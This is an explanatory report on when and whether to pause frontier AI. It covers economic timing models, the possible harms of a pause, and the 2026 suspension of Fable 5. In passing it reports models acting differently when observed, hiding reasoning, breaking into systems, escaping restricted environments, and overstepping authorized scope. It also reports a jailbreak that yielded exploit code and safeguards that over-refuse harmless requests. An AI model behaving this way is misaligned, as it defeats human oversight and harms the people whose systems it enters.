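### Letting safety tests decide the date

A fixed pause ends on the same day whether the system looks safe or dangerous. Bostrom compares it with a policy of testing the system repeatedly and launching when the results are good enough. In his model, the developers initially consider it equally likely that the system's risk of causing catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment.

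If the system is already available, the first test comes after about two months, when safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. Updating on the result with Bayes' rule gives an estimated risk of about 24% if the system passes and 64% if it fails. One pass is weak evidence, because even a system with a 64% risk has a 36% chance of passing. A series of passes is much stronger evidence.

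The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the two policies:

| Scenario | Average wait, fixed pause | Average wait, with tests | Risk at launch, fixed pause | Risk at launch, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available now, 5% progress in the third stage | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Available now, 10% progress in the third stage | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
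| Available in 5 years, 10% progress before it arrives and in the third stage | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

In the second scenario, the tests shorten the average wait by two years and slightly raise the average risk, because systems that look safe launch early. People alive today still benefit, because fewer of them die while waiting. The tests improve expected well-being in all eight scenarios, but only by 0.06% to 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

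This gives a review an advantage over a pause of fixed length, as long as a bad result can delay the launch and a good one can end the wait. Bostrom points out that the advantage disappears if officials ignore the results. It also shrinks if a model behaves better during tests than in use, because developers would then launch too early.

### What economists' models add

The economist Charles Jones reached a more cautious result by looking at income before life expectancy. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he considers an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction for every year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep the income they have gained. They should stop when:

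value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

As people grow richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value they place on a year of life rises relative to their annual consumption. Suppose AI produces 10% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. They should stop AI development when that ratio reaches ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as they grow richer.

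| How the benefit of extra income declines | Years of AI use | Final income compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of income is equally valuable | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using the AI once they value life at five times consumption, so those who already value it at six times consumption should not use the AI at all. Economists have no firm evidence about how much a person 55 times richer would value more money, yet the acceptable risk changes from 4% to one in three depending on the answer.

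When Jones assumes that AI can reduce deaths from disease, the acceptable risk rises greatly, as Bostrom notes. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on AI's ability to extend lives. Someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich but not much healthier has far less reason to hurry. In Bostrom's first model, even if the launch adds 20 years of life, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, rather than 1.9.

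In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers how much money, rather than time, is worth giving up to reduce the risk. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, based on how much people pay to avoid small dangers. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. If the danger were spread over 20 years, spending about 5% of national output each year to remove it could be worthwhile. After allowing for the chance that the spending achieves little, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified under most of his assumptions, without counting future generations.

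Delay and funding for safety research can partly replace each other. In Bostrom's first timing model, with a starting risk of 50%, raising the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50% shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 3%. If more funding could speed up safety research that much, it would be better than a longer pause for people who fear AI and for people who fear delay. That is uncertain, because the research may depend on a few skilled people or on systems that don't exist yet.

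*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that society can adopt one industry at a time. In the model, nobody knows at first whether the technology will cause a disaster, but people learn more over time. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back to the old technology. Waiting keeps that option available until people know more, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up if no disaster occurs.

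In their model, faster technological growth can make it best to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when a more productive technology also does proportionally more damage, because people then lose more if they can't reverse course. Their result supports limiting where people use AI rather than halting it everywhere, since letting low-risk industries go first reduces the loss from delay. This approach helps less against a superintelligence that could kill everyone from the first place it was used, and waiting achieves less if people can only discover the dangers by using the technology.

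### Do future generations count?

Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive, a view that philosophers call "person-affecting". It includes the deaths of all 8.2 billion people but not the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so the first model treats a 20% chance of killing everyone as equally bad as the certain death of 20% of people. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should consider the chance of killing everyone worse, because if only 20% died, the survivors could have children and rebuild.

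Bostrom took the opposite view in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He considered all the people who could live if humanity eventually settled other stars. Delay wastes some of the energy they could use, but the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a few million years make little difference. If humanity goes extinct, none of those people will ever live. On this view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

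Even so, people shouldn't wait millions of years, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against such background risks. Using the same kind of calculation, suppose that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, while other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Humanity would have the best chance of survival if developers waited about 29 years, until the risk from AI was below 1%. With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's basic model puts the best delay for people alive today at eight months. The best delay therefore depends far more on whom the calculation counts than on the discount rate or the death rate.

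The result is also sensitive to other threats. If they had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay would fall from 29 years to eight. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI, and warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk.

The mathematician Olle Häggström strongly objects to Bostrom's decision to publish the calculation for existing people and leave future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the paper's stated limits a "deniability clause" and fears that politicians and AI executives will use the paper to justify a race. He correctly points out that the calculation sometimes favors an immediate launch at a 95% risk, but this happens only if waiting would make AI no safer. With a 3% discount rate, the best choice in the same case is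 never to launch.

Bostrom replies in the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also concedes that people may quote the paper as a general argument for speed. The reply is a reasonable defense of the mathematics, but it means nobody should cite the paper's delays as the best ones overall.

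People alive today may also care about more than their own years of life. They may want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that concern for the young, which favors a longer wait, roughly cancels out concern for elderly parents, which favors a shorter one. His reply addresses concern for living relatives, but not the wish for humanity to survive.

It is unclear how strong that wish is. One reader in the online discussion cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question did not treat extinction as uniquely bad. The same researchers found that more people treated it as uniquely bad when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. Governments are inconsistent too. They plan to keep nuclear waste buried for centuries, but spend much more on people who can vote today.

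### Consent and progress without superintelligence

Häggström also argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without informed consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, but patients can refuse surgery. Bostrom replies that his model describes the trade-off and leaves open who should decide. That reply is consistent, but a company that launched on its own judgment would still be exposing billions of people to a risk they had not agreed to.

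Consent is also a problem for a long pause. A majority that voted to wait 20 years would be deciding for dying people who might prefer to take the risk. The two cases are not quite equal, because a launch would expose everyone to a new danger, while a pause would leave people with diseases they already have. Most people consider it worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, but Bostrom's model does not include this distinction.

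Other readers complained that the model leaves out medical progress without superintelligence. Biologists might slow aging on their own or with specialized AI that poses little danger. This progress hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, since doubling remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 94%. It matters much more for timing. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying in the meantime than they now face over ten years.

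He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, although it could change his answer from months to decades. In reply to readers, he agreed that progress against aging would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow. A pause that stopped the most advanced general-purpose models but let medical AI continue would allow people to test that possibility, and the delay would harm fewer patients.

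## What harms other than delay could a pause cause?

A pause could make AI more dangerous, strengthen the companies that already lead, or prove impossible to end. The timing models mostly omit these effects because they represent a pause as time when people wait and safety research continues. In a 2023 online debate, Nora Belrose warned of such harms in *AI pause will likely backfire*, and Matthew Barnett warned of pauses that never end. Bostrom has since compiled the fullest list, with 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but he gives no probabilities. Most of the evidence is reasoning and parallels with other technologies, because no government has yet halted AI development across the industry.

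### Compute overhang

If a pause stops developers from training new models but chips keep improving, computing power builds up that they can't use for training. When the pause ends, this "compute overhang" lets them train much larger models immediately. Researchers would then have less time to find the faults in one model before a far more capable one replaced it, even though AI would be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such sudden jumps in capability.

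According to Belrose's figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Shorter pauses create a much smaller overhang, and more of it comes from better algorithms than from better chips. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that algorithm research halves the computing power needed for a given image recognition result about every nine months. The table combines the two rates, assuming that research on both chips and algorithms continues at full speed.

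| Length of pause | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 6.3 times | 11 times |

These estimates are probably high. Researchers need large training runs to find out whether a new method works at scale, so a ban on those runs would slow algorithm research. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large training runs, although they would still need chips to run existing models.

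Belrose's essay contains a reason to doubt that the jump would be large. She argues that AI normally advances gradually because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last. If so, 16 times as much computing power would improve AI by much less than a factor of 16.

A government could also reduce the overhang by limiting chip production or by raising the legal limit on training in steps. Belrose considers the first unlikely because consumer electronics and scientific research depend on the same chips, and the second unlikely because politicians may end a pause in a hurry. Even a gradual end would soften the jump without removing it. If a government doubled the limit every six months after a ten-year pause, developers would need two and a half years to catch up with what the chips allow. Their computing power would grow fourfold a year during that time, compared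 with about 1.3-fold from better chips alone.

### Displacement to other developers and countries

A pause in one country can move the work instead of stopping it. Belrose predicts that illegal developers would rent computing power abroad, that the least safety-conscious researchers would take remote jobs with foreign companies, and that other governments would try to attract AI investment during the pause. Some developers would stay and build models that fall just outside the legal definition of a frontier model.

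Displacement doesn't automatically make a pause backfire. Suppose a share *s* of the halted work continues elsewhere, where it is *k* times as dangerous. The pause increases the total danger only if:

s × k > 1

If a pause moves half of AI work elsewhere and stops the rest, the work that moves must become more than twice as dangerous for the total danger to rise. If only a tenth moves, it must become more than ten times as dangerous. Nobody has measured how much AI work would move or how much more dangerous it would become. This calculation also leaves out any additional effort by countries that see a chance to overtake.

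If a pause exempted national security, the AI work it displaced could become especially dangerous. Bostrom expects such an exemption to move AI development from companies to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety research. A pause that also covered military training runs would avoid this, but few governments would accept one unless their rivals did too.

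The argument in the United States is mostly about China. President Trump has written that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure AI will stay under human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says any agreement must be either verifiable beyond doubt or limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's survival.

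How quickly a rival would overtake companies that pause depends on how far behind it is. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the American companies paused and the institute kept its pace, it would catch up in about six months. But a pause could also slow the institute and other developers who are behind, because they learn from the leaders' research and products.

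The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that deregulation does not make a country more secure. His argument is persuasive when a lead in AI lasts only months, and when a model that escapes control would endanger the country that built it as much as any rival. It is an argument against dropping safety rules to beat China, but it doesn't remove the concern that a long halt in one country would put a less careful developer ahead.

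Competing companies face the same problem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar precautions.

People who want a global pause disagree about whether careful developers should keep working until there is one. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes telling them to stop even if others don't. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, in which case the world will depend on having safety-minded people inside the leading companies. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a reply in the newsletter thezvi, holds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to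 continue. It also argues that employees who resign and raise the alarm have an effect. Alexander's concern is stronger the less likely a global pause is, because careful developers who stopped would have given up their influence for little.

### Market concentration

By September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI had all expressed support for slowing down, but they had not agreed on how. Smaller companies objected that a freeze would protect the companies at the top. Bellamy told NPR that the company with the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a slowdown that companies arranged among themselves would favor the few with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects smaller rivals would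 have to sell themselves to a larger company or close.

Like the leaders who want to slow down, these companies have an obvious commercial interest. Whether they are right depends on what the pause covers. A ban on all new training would preserve Bellamy's six-month gap while it lasted. If the ban covered only models more capable than today's best, his institute could keep working and would catch up with the leaders within about six months. An order against a single dangerous model, which the FRONTIER Act would allow, would also leave competitors free to continue.

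In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that the plaintiffs' paid subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result. The suit concerns an alleged agreement between competitors, so a victory would not show that a government-ordered pause is unlawful. But it could discourage companies from coordinating voluntarily, which would leave more of the coordination to governments.

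When a subscription improves more slowly, customers suffer a financial loss but no injury. Concentration could do more serious harm if it gave a few companies enough power to escape political control. But regulators can supervise five developers more easily than fifty.

### Safety research without newer models

Researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by testing their ideas on real models. If a pause prevents newer models from appearing, they can test ideas only on systems whose problems they may already have solved. As evidence, Belrose cites the period before 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory. She judges that this work did little good and spread some misleading ideas. She also argues that safety and capability are hard to separate. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them more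 useful as well as less harmful.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is weak, because a pause today would leave researchers with far better models than they had then. Those models still have serious problems that researchers could usefully work on during a pause. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

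The same example supports part of Belrose's case. In 2023 she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could be much better aligned. A pause then would have frozen research at a level where many people thought alignment was nearly solved, and researchers could not have studied Astra's behavior.

Lawmakers can limit this harm by blocking the release of new models while still letting approved researchers study them. Belrose warns that an approval process would slow safety work. Giving researchers access also carries some risk, as the OpenAI hack showed.

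### Economic losses

One private investor has modeled the financial effects of a two-year pause starting in January 2028 and enforced by an international agency. In the central case, the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 28% immediately and is still down 18% after a year. Frontier developers initially lose 69% of their value. Companies outside the AI industry lose 12% but recover almost completely within a year.

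The length of the pause barely affects these results, because the model assumes that regulators will hold AI progress to half its unregulated rate after the pause. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. Less than 1% of the revenue lost by 2040 falls in the two years of the pause. The model also assumes that without a pause AI revenue would reach about $200 trillion in 2040, more than the whole world produces today. The 28% is therefore mainly an estimate of what investors would lose if they had expected enormous growth and then stopped expecting it.

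Share prices can fall without people losing anything they already have. They would still have the current models, and Rodriguez points out that businesses could keep finding new uses for them. Bostrom has a broader concern that a recession could make people more pessimistic, and that those who expect no growth may fight harder over what there is. That is plausible, but the investor's model doesn't measure it.

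### Pauses that come too early or never end

A pause that comes years before AI is dangerous might look pointless afterwards, and governments would then be less willing to pause when it mattered. Bostrom thinks even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could discredit the people who gave the warning if no catastrophe followed.

An open letter has already tested the second claim. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Developers carried on and no catastrophe followed. Three and a half years later, the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown, and two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. The letter evidently did not discredit later warnings, but a real pause that cost people money and achieved nothing might. Tying a pause to a specific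 test result or incident, instead of a date, would make it less likely to start too early.

Barnett worries that a pause could last too long. In 2023 he saw a 10–50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end. In other fields, some moratoriums have been lifted and others have become permanent. Biologists paused some gene-splicing research in 1974 and resumed it under safety guidelines about two years later. The United States stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the moratorium in 2017. Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium in March 2011, but it became permanent for the reactors it closed.

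Barnett gives two reasons why a pause on AI might become permanent, as the shutdown of Germany's nuclear reactors did. First, if the law requires developers to prove that a model is safe, they can't do so with any existing test, because a model might hide its intentions. Second, the compute overhang grows as the pause continues, which gives officials a good reason not to end it.

Bostrom adds a psychological reason. People often agree to do something unpleasant later, then put it off when the time comes. Officials may likewise postpone a launch when its date arrives, then postpone it again on the next date. They may also have decades left to live and so lose little by waiting. By the time they are old, younger officials with the same preference may have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent such repeated delays unless a single developer or an international body controls the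 timing.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *This Time Is Always Different*, claims that no committee that could hold back a big change until it seemed beneficial has later allowed it, and that such committees have typically blocked change indefinitely. The gene-splicing moratorium is a fair counterexample, because scientists and officials agreed on conditions and then allowed the research. But gene splicing was a small field with few political enemies, while frontier AI has many. Bostrom expects a pause that grows out of a mass movement against AI to be harder to end than one that technical officials design.

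An expiry date like the FRONTIER Act's is the simplest protection, because the pause then ends if no one acts, whereas under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act it would continue.

### Abuse of enforcement powers

Enforcing a pause becomes harder over time because training becomes cheaper. In 2023, Barnett put the cost of 10²⁴ operations at about $1 million. At that rate, training a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have cost roughly $100 million. If prices halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls to about $6 million after ten years and $400,000 after twenty, even without better algorithms. A government that today needs to watch a few companies and their data centers would eventually have to watch thousands of businesses and universities. Barnett concludes that only something close to a global police state could maintain a pause for more than a few decades,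 though he is unsure of this.

His conclusion doesn't apply to a pause of months or a few years, when inspectors would need to visit only the largest data centers. Even then, governments could misuse the power to shut a developer down. In early 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, which the political scientist Yascha Mounk discussed with the AI policy analyst Dean Ball. The designation shows that officials will use strong measures against a developer that refuses their terms, though it was not a pause. Requiring officials to justify each order at a hearing makes such misuse harder.

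An international pause could also lead to violence. Belrose quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban and has written that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Supporters reply that a treaty needs some threat behind it, but if one country wrongly accused another of cheating, the pause could cause a war.

### One country or many?

The table shows how each harm changes with the number of countries that take part.

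| Harm | Pause in one country | International pause |
|---|---|---|
| Compute overhang | Limited, because foreign developers keep using new chips | Large after a long pause, unless the agreement covers chips |
| Displacement | Likely, to foreign developers | Limited to secret programs and countries that refuse to join |
| Market concentration | Foreign companies gain | Today's leaders gain if the pause stops everyone |
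| Lost safety research | Partial, if researchers can study foreign models | Nobody has newer models to study |
| Economic loss | Mostly in the country that pauses | Worldwide |
| Permanence | Foreign competition creates pressure to end it | Little outside pressure to end it |
| Abuse of enforcement | By a national government | By an international body or powerful members |

Stricter international enforcement makes AI development less likely to move to other countries, but it also makes a pause more likely to become permanent and the enforcement powers more likely to be abused. Belrose therefore opposes a pause whether it covers all countries or only some. She thinks a global pause is unlikely, and that if governments did achieve one, the risk of permanent tyranny would outweigh the benefits.

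Bostrom describes a compromise that avoids much of this. If American and Chinese developers were about to build dangerous systems at the same time, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centers were idle. This would leave little time for an overhang to build up and would not need a world government, but it would achieve less than a long pause if safety research progresses slowly.

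### How much is at stake on each side?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in November 2026 that the stakes of overregulation are tiny compared with those of underregulation. Her argument works well against several of the harms in the table, because people could recover from a fall in share prices, a less competitive market or a few years without better models, but not from extinction. Even failed campaigns for a pause can do good. Bostrom notes that governments and companies might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

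The argument is weaker against compute overhang, displacement and lost safety research, because these could themselves cause the catastrophe that the pause is meant to prevent. The stakes are then equally large with or without a pause, so the decision depends on the probability of catastrophe in each case. If the additional research time lowered a 20% risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, while displacement and overhang raised it by three, the pause would increase the risk to 21%. If displacement and overhang raised it by only one point, the risk would fall to 19%, which on Grace's view would be worth a great deal of lost revenue.

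## What happened when AI models were held back in 2026?

The US government and the leading developers held back several frontier models in 2026, usually for a few days or weeks. The best-documented case is the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. One study found that programmers got about as much done without the model. There appears to be no published estimate of how much misuse this or any other halt prevented.

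### The June suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) recorded losing access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later. An error message told him to use Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic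 model that was still available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

The administration feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Its concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

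Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and exposed only what other models could also find. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts. The directive had given no details of the danger.

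Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, but if the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little misuse by this route, because an attacker could have used another model. The suspension might still have blocked a more serious jailbreak that nobody had reported.

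On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported technique. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power.

Londoño (2026) complains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to sell or what made them safe enough to sell again. He writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes government approval of AI models, but his complaint doesn't depend on that view. A hearing like the one in the FRONTIER Act would have required officials to respond to Anthropic's claim about other models.

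### What the safeguards cost users

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and send suspicious ones to a weaker model. The classifier Anthropic added in June blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate.

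Anthropic said the original safeguards diverted fewer than 5% of sessions, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that they diverted 8% of its benchmark tasks, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government* (2026). After the model came back, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts. These complaints can't establish how often this happened.

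By a rough calculation, the suspension probably withheld more use of Fable 5 in 2026 than the new classifier did. During the suspension, every user had to go elsewhere for 19 days. If use stayed constant and the classifier diverted an additional 1% of sessions, it would take 1,900 days, or more than five years, to divert as many sessions as the suspension did. At an additional 5%, it would take about a year. However, the classifier's burden falls mostly on programmers and security staff.

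Anthropic separately chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a change in August reduced biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

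It is hard to argue that the June order delayed new medicines, because drug researchers could not have used Fable 5 for that work even without it. Anthropic says the alternative to its broad block was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, so the block also gave everyone else earlier access.

### Did programmers get less done?

The suspension gave researchers a natural experiment because the government, not users, chose its dates. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. She measured their pull requests on the public site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the project "merges" if it accepts the change.

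Hua compared the share of pull requests merged within seven days during the suspension with the share before and after it, when Fable 5 was available. She then subtracted the change over the same dates among 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a holiday.

| Outcome | Difference with Fable 5 available (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
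|---|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within 1 hour | 0.0 | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Closed without merging | −0.5 | −3.0 to +2.1 |
| Reversed within 30 days of merging | 0.0 | −0.4 to +0.4 |
| Merged within 7 days, including requests that name no model | +0.5 | −2.3 to +3.3 |

The programmers each opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 afterwards. That is about 95 each over the 19 days. By the estimate in the last row, each programmer merged about half a pull request fewer than they would have with Fable 5, or about three fewer at the top of the interval.

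The most likely explanation is that programmers had a good substitute. Before the suspension, 82% of the pull requests that credited a Claude model credited Fable 5. During the suspension, under 1% did, and three-quarters credited Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test, but Hua suggests that it could already do most of the tasks programmers give to AI models.

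Merging is a crude measure of useful work. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, programmers merged their own changes 95% of the time, usually without anyone else's approval. More than 90% of pull requests were merged even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. Hua could not measure time saved or whether the programmers put off their hardest problems. She also identified models from descriptions that appear in only about 1% of merged Claude pull requests, although her results were similar when she included the programmers' other work.

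The timing also limits how far the study's findings apply to other halts. The research firm Gartner (2026) expected little immediate effect on organizations because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Removing a model after a year, when companies had built products on it, would be far more disruptive. Even in June, Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every internal tool that called the suspended models, switch it to another model and check whether the replacement met their own rules. Nobody seems to have estimated the total work involved.

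Demand after the suspension is consistent with Hua's result. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 27% of the pull requests that her programmers credited to Claude named Fable 5. Two months after release, Fable 5 accounted for 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic models and had stopped gaining share, according to payment data in Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). But Fable 5 was expensive, so some customers may have chosen a cheaper model even though they thought Fable 5 was better.

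### Cyber defenders and misuse

The evidence on cyber defense is anecdotal. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that more than 100 security professionals signed an open letter saying the order had removed tools they needed, though the site could only partly verify this. Before the suspension, other defenders found Fable 5 too restrictive to be useful. Snyk, a security company, cites an IBM researcher's complaint that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related."

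Organizations using Mythos 5 probably lost more, because it had fewer restrictions. American organizations in the first group waited two weeks to get it back, and other partners, including foreign ones, waited longer. However, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that defenders' main difficulty is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, since the models find so many. A team with a long list of known flaws could have kept patching them during the suspension. It would have fallen behind only if it needed Mythos 5 for the repairs, or if the model would have found a more urgent flaw.

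Evidence of misuse is just as thin. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to harm, but attackers have no reason to report their successes. A possible longer-term harm is that other countries will build their own frontier models or buy from less restrictive suppliers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the order gives them a reason to do so, which is plausible but is a prediction.

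### The voluntary halts

Developers also stopped some of their own work, mostly after their models had broken into other organizations' systems or escaped a restricted environment.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release (summer) | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its model Astra had critical hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
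| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments (summer) | Models gained access to real systems during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its frontier models (September) | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | No end date announced in September |
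| Anthropic's training of its next model (November) | No incident; Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first | At least six weeks |

The summer pause at OpenAI covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company more strictly isolated model-written code from the internet and its own networks, and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work.

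OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and this extra computing continues after the pause. Some safety research also stopped, which is the harm Belrose warned about. OpenAI reduced this harm by moving safety work into the new environments first.

Customers may not notice the delay for some time. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the pause to affect later releases but not the next ones. Liu also reports that online commenters suspect a company could blame safety for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't rule this out, so they can't be sure how much of any delay the pause caused.

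Anthropic's summer pause is harder to assess. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

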